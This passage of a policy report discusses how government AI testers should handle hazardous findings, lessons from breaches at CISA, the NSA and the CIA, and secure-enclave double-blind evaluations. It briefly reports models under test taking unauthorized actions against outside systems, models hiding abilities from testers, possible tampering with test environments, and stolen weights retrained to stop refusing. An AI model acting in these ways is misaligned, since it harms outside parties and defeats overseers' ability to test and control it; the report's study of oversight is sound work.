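A rule for AI testers would need to define a hazardous finding. The board's test in 2012 was whether someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term. Eighteen well-informed people split 12 to 6 over how to apply this sensible standard to one paper. The government sought more precision in its March 2012 policy, which listed 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. NIH then checked 785 projects that used listed agents and found 10 of concern. But a fixed list omits whatever its drafters did not foresee, and AI abilities change faster than the list of known pathogens.

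An AI tester could combine the two approaches by using a short list of subjects to trigger a review and the board's test to decide the outcome. The reviewers should also ask what an expert could work out from the redacted version, since participants at the WHO meeting thought redacting the flu papers would fail for this reason. Redaction works better when only a small part is dangerous. In 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published articles on a new type of botulinum toxin after the authors agreed to remove its genetic sequence. Redaction could work similarly for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

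The definition should exclude the tester's own mistakes. If Congress applied the pathogen law's rule on accident notices to CAISI, the center would have to refuse a request for an incident report like the one UK AISI published about its July 2026 tests. CAISI could remove any dangerous details from such a report, as it would from any other finding.

The rule must also specify who decides. The NSABB could only advise, and NIH's director, on his lawyers' advice, told its members that they had no authority to redact a paper. Neither CAISI nor the developer would be a good judge, since either might call an embarrassing result hazardous. White House officials halted most of CAISI's reports in June 2026 without publishing any criteria. A small panel independent of CAISI, the developer and the White House, with security clearances and the power to order a redaction, would be more credible. It should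 have to give written reasons, including any dissenting views, as the NSABB did.

The government should decide who can receive restricted findings before it has any to share. For a flaw in a model's safeguards, the list might include the developer, other developers whose models could have the same weakness, and foreign testers such as UK AISI. The Congressional Research Service suggests that recipients of sensitive research could be vetted like people who handle select agents. That would answer Campbell's question about who qualifies, but not the one about who holds the data. If CAISI held it, Congress would probably have to pass a FOIA exemption for unclassified findings. Officials should also settle the export rules in advance, so that a tester who shares a finding carefully doesn't face more legal trouble than one who publishes it.

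Finally, each decision to withhold needs a review date. Imperiale has suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information instead of releasing it all at once. For an AI safeguard flaw, the panel could review the decision when the developer releases a fix, or after 90 days if there is none. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous might stay secret for years, but the panel should still have to renew the restriction periodically and explain why. Outsiders sometimes find that a result is less dangerous than it first seemed. According to the National Academies, some people think this happened with published papers on mousepox and botulinum, and that nobody would have found out if only a few experts had seen them.

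## Break-ins and leaks at agencies that held dangerous information

The law on dangerous pathogens keeps their locations out of FOIA releases, but a hacker or a dishonest employee could still take the list. In January 2024, an intruder broke into a US government system that held chemical plants' descriptions of their own vulnerabilities. Several years earlier, the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had lost control of hacking tools, and attacks using the NSA's tools disrupted hospitals and cost companies billions of dollars.

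### What chemical plants had to submit

From 2007 to 2023, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required American chemical plants to tell the government a great deal about their security. The plants sent the documents through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the same initials as the 2015 cybersecurity law) ran the system at the time of the break-in.

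Any plant that held more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to complete a survey. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that the survey could cover each chemical's amount, concentration, temperature, pressure and type of container. High-risk plants also had to assess their own vulnerabilities and submit a security plan, which could describe their fences, locks, alarms and computer defenses. An assessment might mention poor training or a lack of resources, according to CISA's (2024) letter to the plants. These plants also submitted the names and birth dates of employees and visitors seeking access to restricted areas, so that officials could check them against a terrorist watch list.

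A thief who read a plant's complete file would learn which dangerous chemicals the plant held and where its owner thought the defenses were weak. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent, told Congress that much of the information in CSAT might be publicly available. That may be true of a plant's address, but probably not of the owner's assessment of the plant's weaknesses.

The program lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA then blocked companies from using CSAT but did not take it completely offline until the break-in six months later. The files stayed in the system, and some may have dated from 2007. It was unclear how current they were, according to Nextgov's *CISA infrastructure tool targeted in January breach, agency says* (2024). Plants rarely move and birth dates don't change, though other details in old files,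 such as a plant's fencing, may be out of date.

Deleting the files or moving them to a computer with no internet connection would have protected them from this intruder even if nobody had noticed him. The same steps would protect an AI tester's copy of an old safeguard design from a similar intruder. NIST has not said how long CAISI may keep such a copy.

### How the break-in came to light

The intruder got in through a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access equipment and had access between January 23 and 26, 2024. On January 19, CISA had ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same equipment. Its director, Jen Easterly, later wrote that CISA had "rapidly complied" with its own order, in a letter included as an exhibit to Senator Chuck Grassley's follow-up inquiry (Grassley, 2025). Ivanti did not release a patch until January 31, so CISA could not have installed one before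 the break-in.

The accounts differ on who noticed the intruder. CISA told the plants it had identified the activity on January 26, and Cybersecurity Dive credits the agency's own scanning systems. Easterly told Grassley that a security researcher and one of CISA's vendors had alerted the agency on January 25 and 26. Both accounts could be true if the scans confirmed the tips.

The intruder also compromised a second system, CISA Gateway. Grassley worried that this had exposed critical information about how American infrastructure operates.

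### Five months before the plants heard

CISA took CSAT offline immediately but was slow to warn the people affected. Reporters broke the story in March, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. DHS decided on March 25, 59 days after the discovery, that the break-in was a "major incident" under federal law and told Congress four days later. CISA's letter to the plants is dated June 20, 146 days after the discovery.

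A proper investigation takes time, and an early warning may turn out to be a false alarm. But CISA knew in January that someone had broken in, and it had the names of the companies that had filed documents. That was enough for a short warning. The plants lost almost five months in which they could have moved an alarm or changed a guard schedule. (The SEC was slower still to disclose the EDGAR intrusion.)

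It is also unclear how many people learned that their data was at risk. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people, a figure that matches the legal threshold for this kind of major incident. DHS told Congress that the files for the terrorist checks covered 506,191 people. CISA couldn't write to them because it had never had permission to collect their addresses. It asked the plants to notify them voluntarily and without payment, and offered 18 months of identity protection to people whose names the plants had submitted since December 2015.

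Collecting fewer details left less for a thief to take, but it also made it harder to warn people. An AI tester could find this even harder. If a thief copied the tester's notes on an unfixed flaw in a web browser, the browser's users would be in danger, and the tester would have no list of them. It could only tell the browser's maker and hope for a quick fix.

### What CISA could not rule out

In public, CISA emphasized that it had found no evidence of stolen data. It told the plants in June that its investigation had ended without finding that the intruder had gone beyond the Ivanti equipment. DHS had been franker with Congress in April, while the investigation was still under way. It said that CSAT was "antiquated" and gave investigators little visibility, so CISA could not "disprove access or exfiltration" (copying data out of a system) "with a high degree of confidence". Kelly Murray,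 a CISA official, still said in a June webinar that the agency could not rule out unauthorized access.

Finding no evidence of a theft is more reassuring when investigators have records that would probably have revealed one. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a theft occurred. If their records would reveal a theft 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 5%. If the records would reveal it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 41%. These numbers are hypothetical, but CISA's description of CSAT suggests that the agency was closer to the second case.

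CISA had encrypted the files, which is the best reason to think they stayed secret, but investigators found copies of the encryption keys stored in the same system. CISA maintained that the system's design would have hidden the keys from the intruder. This may be correct, but when Grassley wrote in March 2025, he had still not received the forensic results that might confirm it.

DHS judged the risk of harm to be "moderate". Grassley drew attention to that rating because the intruder had access for two days. The rating seems reasonable for the people in the personnel files, since fewer than 1% of the records contained details such as passport numbers, but it covered only those people. DHS gave Congress no rating of the danger to people living near plants whose security plans the intruder might have read.

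The personal data also made the break-in a major incident and triggered the notices. If an AI tester lost a safeguard design but no personal data, a different legal test might determine whether it had to tell Congress.

### The NSA's lost hacking tools

As of April 2024, DHS had no evidence that anyone had misused the personal data in CSAT. The damage from the NSA's loss is much better documented.

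In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools that dated from 2013. *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, by the security expert Schneier (2019), says most people believe the group was a front for the Russian government. It also relays a finding that Chinese hackers had used the tools 14 months before the Shadow Brokers released them. The two groups may have stolen the tools separately, or one may have stolen them from the other, but Schneier doubted that anyone knew.

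NSA employee Nghia Pho may have lost some of the agency's material unintentionally. He took material home between 2010 and 2015, and Russian hackers allegedly stole secret documents and hacking tools from his home computer, according to The Hacker News. This does not establish where the Shadow Brokers got their files, but it means an agency's defenses may not help if its staff can carry secrets out of the building.

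In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the NSA had already told Microsoft about the flaw, but not the public, and Microsoft had released a fix in March.

On May 12, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. WannaCry disrupted at least 34% of England's National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites an estimate of more than 19,000 canceled appointments. In five areas, patients had to travel farther for emergency care.

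NHS trusts had been warned to install Microsoft's fix two months before the WannaCry attack, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds*. Windows users each had to update their own computers, whereas OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for everyone at once because it ran the product itself. If an AI tester finds a flaw in software that users must update themselves, its notes may stay dangerous for months after the fix comes out.

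A second attack, NotPetya, began on June 27. The Council on Foreign Relations (2018) reports that it spread to about 200,000 computers through a Microsoft flaw that the NSA leak had made public. The shipping company Maersk spent roughly $300 million to recover. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the total damage in the billions of dollars. In 2020, prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The prosecutors alleged that just three victims had lost nearly $1 billion. One of the three, the Pennsylvania hospital system Heritage Valley, lost the use of its most important computers for about a week, including those for surgery and radiology.

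The NSA's loss was only one cause of this damage. The attackers wrote their own destructive programs, and many victims had not installed a fix that had been available for months. The NSA had also kept the Windows flaw secret in order to exploit it. An AI tester normally has no reason to do this and can report a flaw as soon as it finds one, which gives thieves less time to steal it. That advantage could shrink if the tester's parent agency also conducts cyberattacks and wants to keep the flaw secret for its own use.

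### The theft from the CIA

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. A CIA task force investigated and reported that October. The Justice Department later filed part of the report in a court case, and Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. He attached the excerpt to a letter to the Director of National Intelligence (Wyden, 2020).

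The task force concluded that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. Nobody had set up the network to monitor what its users did, so the CIA couldn't estimate the amount more precisely and learned of the theft only a year later, from WikiLeaks. If the thief had been working for a foreign government that kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". A government that stole model weights would probably keep quiet too, whereas the documents that hackers stole from the European Medicines Agency ended up online.

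The excerpt describes other basic failures. Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The center had no effective controls on removable storage, and users could see old files indefinitely. It had no plan for limiting the damage if its tools got out. The CIA also failed to act on warning signs about one or more people with access to its secrets. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure, so nobody was accountable for lapses.

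Yet the network had passed its official security check and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. CISA had also assessed its own systems against NIST's standards before using them. A developer that asks whether a government system has official approval should therefore also ask who monitors the system and how quickly they would notice someone copying out a large amount of data. The withheld US framework reportedly requires detailed access logs for models under review, but the logs would help only if someone reads them.

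The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the CIA folder containing the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy. The task force also noted that WikiLeaks had published older versions of some tools when the folder held newer, more usable ones. This indirect evidence gives some support to dividing material into compartments, as UK AISI does with its access groups.

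The loss forced the CIA to shut down some operations and alerted foreign adversaries to its methods, according to IOL. It did not lead to a known attack on the scale of WannaCry, possibly in part because WikiLeaks had published mostly manuals and only a limited amount of the tools' code by the time of the task force's report.

Wyden thought the problem went beyond one CIA center. Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the cybersecurity orders that DHS gives other agencies, expecting them to do better on their own. In June 2020, he complained that they still had not added a second login check to protect their internet domain names, which DHS had ordered other agencies to do in January 2019. The intelligence agencies' inspector general had also found that 20 earlier security recommendations remained unaddressed.

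These lapses are old, and the agencies may have corrected them. But developers have reason to ask whether they did, because Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a leading role in reviewing their models. An intelligence agency has experience with secrets and staff with security clearances, but the CIA's report shows that neither guarantees good computer security. The inspector general's detailed findings were classified, so outsiders could not easily check whether security had improved.

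### Why stolen weights resemble stolen tools

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the NSA's loss to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", Fortune (2017) reported. The comparison conveys how serious the loss was, but it understates the problem because hacking tools can be copied. A stolen missile is missing from the warehouse, and a thief can fire it only once. Copying a hacking tool leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can use the copy immediately and repeatedly, and can give it to others, after which nobody can recall it. De Tomas Colatin, in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, notes that users also adapted one leaked tool to work against newer versions of the software it targeted.

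Model weights have all of these properties. A thief with enough computing power could run the model outside the developer's filters and monitoring, and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer could ban the thief's account, but that wouldn't disable the stolen copy.

Installing Microsoft's fix protected a computer from the leaked Windows tool. Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because no software update can protect against a model that is good at finding flaws. Defenders can repair each flaw the model finds, but the thief can tell it to look for another.

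In other respects, weights are harder to steal and use, because they are large and need expensive computers to run. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. The CIA estimated that it lost between 180 gigabytes, less than a tenth of such a model, and 34 terabytes, enough for 17 of them. A limit on how much data can leave a system would therefore protect weights much better than it would protect a short description of a jailbreak.

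A thief's advantage might also fade fairly quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, someone could soon download similar hacking ability for free, although the result covers only cyber tasks. Half a year is still a long time for an attacker, given that WannaCry struck about a month after the Shadow Brokers published the tool it used.

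### Whether developers are safer custodians

A model can also do harm during a test without being stolen. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI took unauthorized action against outside systems or people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Meta's incident followed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

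*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that UK AISI had not designed its monitoring to follow the test in real time. But AISI published its account on August 4, a week after it discovered the problem. Comparing this with CISA's 146 days is not entirely fair, because AISI was explaining its own test rather than tracing a hidden intruder. Still, it shows that a government tester can disclose an embarrassing failure quickly.

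AI developers have also missed security incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems during tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration error caused the incidents. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August or later, because the search had missed the set of transcripts containing it. A further search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic was able to search again because it had kept the necessary records, which CISA and the CIA largely had not done.

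These cases don't show whether developers would guard the same secrets better or worse than a government. CISA, the NSA and the CIA are well-known examples because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often agencies keep secrets safely. Companies' failures may be harder to count, because a US agency has to tell Congress about a major incident, while a company may be able to keep quiet about a theft of its research. The Mythos intrusion in April 2026 involved a developer's contractor rather than a government's.

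For model weights, the number of organizations holding a copy may matter more than which one is safer. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year and a more careful government agency has a 2% chance. If both hold a copy and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it is 6.9%, so the agency's copy adds to the danger even though the agency is safer than the developer.

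An agency may also store one company's secrets alongside those of other companies. A break-in at one developer would mostly expose that developer's material, but CAISI has agreements with five developers, and an intruder there might reach documents from all of them. Storing each company's documents separately would reduce this risk. CSAT had extra access controls between its applications, but after the break-in CISA still had to notify every company that had taken part in the program.

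The tester has to hold its own findings for at least a while, but it can shorten that time, for instance by deleting the working details of an attack once the developer has fixed the flaw and confirmed the repair. Deleting them would make it harder to check later whether the flaw had returned, so the tester might leave the details with the developer and keep only a summary.

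## Testing a model inside a sealed computing environment

Most government testers send prompts to the developer's servers, so they never hold the model weights and can't leak them. But the developer can then read every question. A secure enclave, which hides its memory even from the machine's operator, could protect both sides. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the tester loads its questions, and neither sees what the other put in.

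OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this purpose, has helped run two trials. The 2024 trial, with UK AISI and Anthropic, used a public model and public questions. The 2026 trial used a commercial Google model and secret questions.

### Why testers need secrecy too

Most proposals for outside testing protect only the developer's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues argue that testers need protection as well, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Accidental training on test questions seems to be common. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

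A developer that knows only the scoring method can also game the test. Suppose a tester measures a safety filter only by the share of harmful requests it catches. A developer that knew this could set the filter to block almost everything, which would earn an excellent score but make the product useless. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need software to detect one, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests.

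Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this promise, and were unsure whether developers apply it to outside tests. Testers working under voluntary agreements have little leverage to demand stronger guarantees, but a badly written law requiring developers to allow testing could give testers more leverage than developers and put the model's security at risk.

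One good objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet testers and that tests unrelated to national security could be more open. Another good objection is that developers know their own models best and could help. After an early audit by ARC (now METR), Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would give testers much of the same benefit, though testers might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

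The objection about quality seems more serious for a government tester. UK AISI misconfigured some of its July 2026 runs, and a developer that can see a test is one of the few outsiders likely to notice such a mistake. A tester could reduce the problem by showing its questions to another government's institute, or by publishing the harmless ones once it stops using them.

### How a sealed test works

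A company that rents out computers can in principle read whatever its customers store in memory. It can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and return false results. An enclave is meant to prevent both.

At the factory, the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A cloud company employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support it.

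The two parties then need to know which software is running inside the enclave. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the test program, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hardware signs the list of hashes to produce a report called an attestation. Each party sends a random number with its request and checks that the same number appears in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also includes an encryption key that the enclave made when it started. Only the software described in the report can read what the parties encrypt with that key.

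An attestation identifies the program an enclave is running but doesn't show that the program is harmless. It would still be valid if the program emailed every question to the developer. The parties therefore have to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. This is difficult because compiling the same code twice can produce slightly different files, for example if the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the public code gets the same file and the same hash. If someone had substituted a different program, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch. The source code for the chip's lowest-level software isn't public, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for that part.

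Next, each side submits its code for the other to review. The developer's code runs the model, and the tester's code sends it questions and processes the answers. Either side can first share a mock version, such as a fake model or invented questions, so the other can write compatible code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, doesn't run any code until both sides have approved it.

The code itself may contain secrets, such as how the model's layers fit together. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side black out its sensitive lines. A program then checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, which would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. Without learning how the model works, the tester could then be confident that the hidden code can't send the tester's questions anywhere.

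After checking the attestation, the developer uploads its weights and the tester uploads its questions, each over an encrypted connection. The program runs and releases the results to one or both parties, as agreed beforehand. Then the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary key. Whoever rented the machine has one extra power, to switch it off early.

### The 2024 trial

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe what they believe was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organizations. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an H100 and an AMD processor that encrypts its memory. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of UK AISI's secret questions.

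The participants, all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write and approve the test and get the results. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some wanted a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser.

If the assets had been real, the trial would have exposed some secrets. It hid the model's weights from UK AISI's side and the questions from Anthropic, but UK AISI's side could see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could see the code that fed the questions to the model.

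Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, concluded from this trial and an earlier project on social media that companies could no longer use secrecy as a conclusive excuse for refusing outside researchers. That seems premature, since a company with a valuable architecture could reasonably have refused the 2024 arrangement. They argue more convincingly that testers still could not insist on an awkward research question, because the model's owner could reject any question in OpenMined's projects up to then. They suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research.

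### The Gemini trial

Google DeepMind announced the next trial on August 27, 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Trask, Messing and colleagues give a fuller account in their technical report. This time Google loaded the real weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Two organizations tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

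The enclave ran on one Google Cloud machine with a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Neither tester could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI decrypted the responses to its own questions, and its staff graded them.

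The trial went well beyond the one in 2024, because both sides had something to lose. It showed that a large company's lawyers and security staff would approve such a test and that the software could run a commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues published no scores, so the trial doesn't show how safe Gemini is. They also describe no attempt to steal the weights or the questions, which would have been a harder test of the enclave.

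The published setup also reveals something about the model's size. An H100 of this type has 80 gigabytes of memory, so unless Google kept part of the model elsewhere, Flash Lite has fewer than 40 billion weights if each takes two bytes, or fewer than 80 billion if each takes one. Google was evidently willing to let people work this out, but it might not be for a more advanced model.

### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

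Trask, Messing and colleagues report that Gemini relies on some of Google's own functions, and that rewriting it to use only open-source ones would have been too much work for this project. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. Google told AVERI about this limitation in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

A related problem was that outsiders could not exactly reproduce the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Its source is open, however, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report.

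These weaknesses matter more together than separately. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide its questions. It owned the machines, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and verified the report on what was running.

Google's secrets were much safer, because AVERI never had control of the hardware. The trial therefore protected the developer better than the tester, the imbalance Bucknall and colleagues had complained about. Still, the enclave probably protected AVERI better than a promise not to log its prompts would have. Someone can leave a log running by mistake, but reading prompts out of this enclave would probably have taken a deliberate effort or a software flaw.

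The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues when it audited an enclave system that WhatsApp built for AI features. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have got around the privacy protections, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An AI tester should want a similar audit before loading dangerous questions into an enclave.

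Running the enclave on a neutral company's cloud would reduce the need to trust Google. The 2024 trial ran on Azure, which belonged to neither party. But Google would have to put its weights on a competitor's machines. Alternatively, the parties could leave the enclave on Google's cloud and have someone else verify the attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone could run the service that checks it. That would fix one of the three weaknesses at little risk to the weights.

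### Proving which model took the test

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this. At the end of a test, the enclave signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and adds it to a public log. A customer can later ask for an attestation that the model answering their prompts has the hash recorded in the log.

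The record would also show if a tester had changed its questions after seeing an embarrassing score, because the hash of the new questions would not match the recorded one. If the tester published its questions years later, anyone could confirm that they were the ones it had used. In this design, the tester and a regulator agree on the code and questions beforehand, so at least one other body has seen the test.

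Developers can mislead the public even with genuine scores. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a finding that one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. A sealed test wouldn't stop this if the developer could choose which results to release, but a log of every run would make the selection obvious.

The prototype was slow because it used Amazon enclaves without GPUs. It ran a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on an ordinary GPU. Newer hardware would remove most of that delay. But hardware can't ensure that a test is sound, so the enclave will sign an incorrect score if the answer key is wrong.

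### How much slower an enclave is

Trask, Messing and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at "less than 5%". They took this figure from a 2023 post on Nvidia's technical blog and reported no measurement of their own. The account of the 2024 trial also cites a figure below 5% from an earlier source.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger loss on the same type of Google Cloud machine. With the protection on, the machine produced about 15% fewer tokens per second with a model of 7 billion weights and about 17% fewer with one of 30 billion. (Their headline figures of 17.7% and 21.1% express the same gaps as a share of the lower speed.)

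*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) helps explain why the results differ so much. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested a machine with eight newer B200 GPUs. It lost only 1% to 3% of its performance with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard setups. Calculations on the GPU run at nearly full speed. The delay comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. Each instruction to the GPU took about 16 microseconds with the protection on and 3.5 without it. In a simulated model that needed about 181 instructions for each step, the protected machine took 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one. Recording all the instructions in advance and sending them as a single batch reduced the slowdown to 4%.

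Even a 40% loss in performance would rarely matter to a tester, because a safety test might run for only a few hours. The same loss is expensive for a company that serves millions of customers all day. Trask, Messing and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as the timings from 2024 had already suggested.

### Research on a model's internals

Both trials sent fixed questions to a model and collected its answers. A tester may need to look at a model's activations to find an ability that it hides during tests. This kind of access is still highly limited, but Brundage and colleagues expect it to become more important as testers reach the limits of prompting.

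An enclave can allow some access to a model's internals. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran UK AISI's open-source tool for reading activations on GLM-5.1 inside an enclave across eight H200 GPUs. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion weights, so enclaves can already handle models far too large for one H100. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made the work 33% to 38% slower, mainly because the tool prevents the software from sending instructions in batches. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

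Research on a model's internals is hard to plan in advance, which is a bigger problem than speed. A researcher looks at one layer, notices something odd, and writes new code to investigate it. The approval process requires the developer to review that code before it runs. In the 2024 trial, everything except the computing took almost 27 minutes. At that pace, 40 experiments a week would need about 18 hours of joint meetings. The parties would get faster with practice and could approve groups of related experiments at once, but broader approval lets the researcher learn more about the model than the developer may have intended.

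*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would let testers take certain measurements inside a model without seeing its weights, with limits on what data may leave the enclave. The proposal treats the enclave hardware as ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

### Other problems that enclaves leave open

An enclave does much more to protect trade secrets than hazardous findings, because it protects information only while that information is inside. AVERI's questions existed on other computers before the Gemini trial, and AVERI could read the answers afterward. If a model gave working instructions for a chemical weapon, the tester would have to guard them like any other dangerous file, which CISA and the CIA both had trouble doing. FOIA would also apply to any results that a US agency received.

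Enclaves may also do little to contain a model that misbehaves. The system computes the hashes as the software loads, and Trask, Messing and colleagues warn that an administrator who could log in afterward might change the code without affecting the signed report. A model might be able to do the same, though they speculate that if a model tampered with its test environment, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A test that needs the internet, like UK AISI's in July 2026, would also require an outgoing connection, which a sealed test is supposed to block.

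The largest models may still not fit on one machine. A trillion-weight model can take up two terabytes, while the eight B200s in Asad and Grunseid's machine have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. Developers can compress the weights or use several machines, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure the encrypted links between machines. Larger clusters might also leak in new ways. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of a model's design even if nobody can read the messages.

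Someone also has to guard the building, because enclave designers have tended to accept weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Google did this in the Gemini trial, and it had a strong incentive to protect its own weights. If a government ran the enclave on its own site, the developer would have to trust the government's guards as well as its software.

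## The safeguards developers would want before giving deep access

The terms developers set for private evaluators are the clearest evidence of what they would ask of a government. Those terms mainly cover confidentiality and publication, with much less on what should happen after a leak. Developers' likely demands on breach notices, damages and deletion therefore have to be inferred from what went wrong elsewhere.

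### What developers have said and signed

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by large AI companies, has published a report on how its members use outside assessors. In its view, assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" and show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it, and developers should protect their weights and training data. The forum describes these as current practices, not standards, and says its members' approaches differ. In its public *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the forum also welcomed a plan by NIST, a US agency, for a standard on AI testing.

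The minimum rule is reasonable, but how well it works depends largely on who decides what is necessary. A tester can't ask for an internal incident report if it doesn't know the report exists.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is more specific because it includes excerpts from the company's contracts. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. Confidential information includes the contract's terms, the outputs of unreleased models, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using those models. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

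These definitions are broad. If an evaluator tested a version of a model without safeguards and found that it could plan a cyberattack, OpenAI would probably never release that version, so the finding could stay confidential even after the ordinary version went on sale.

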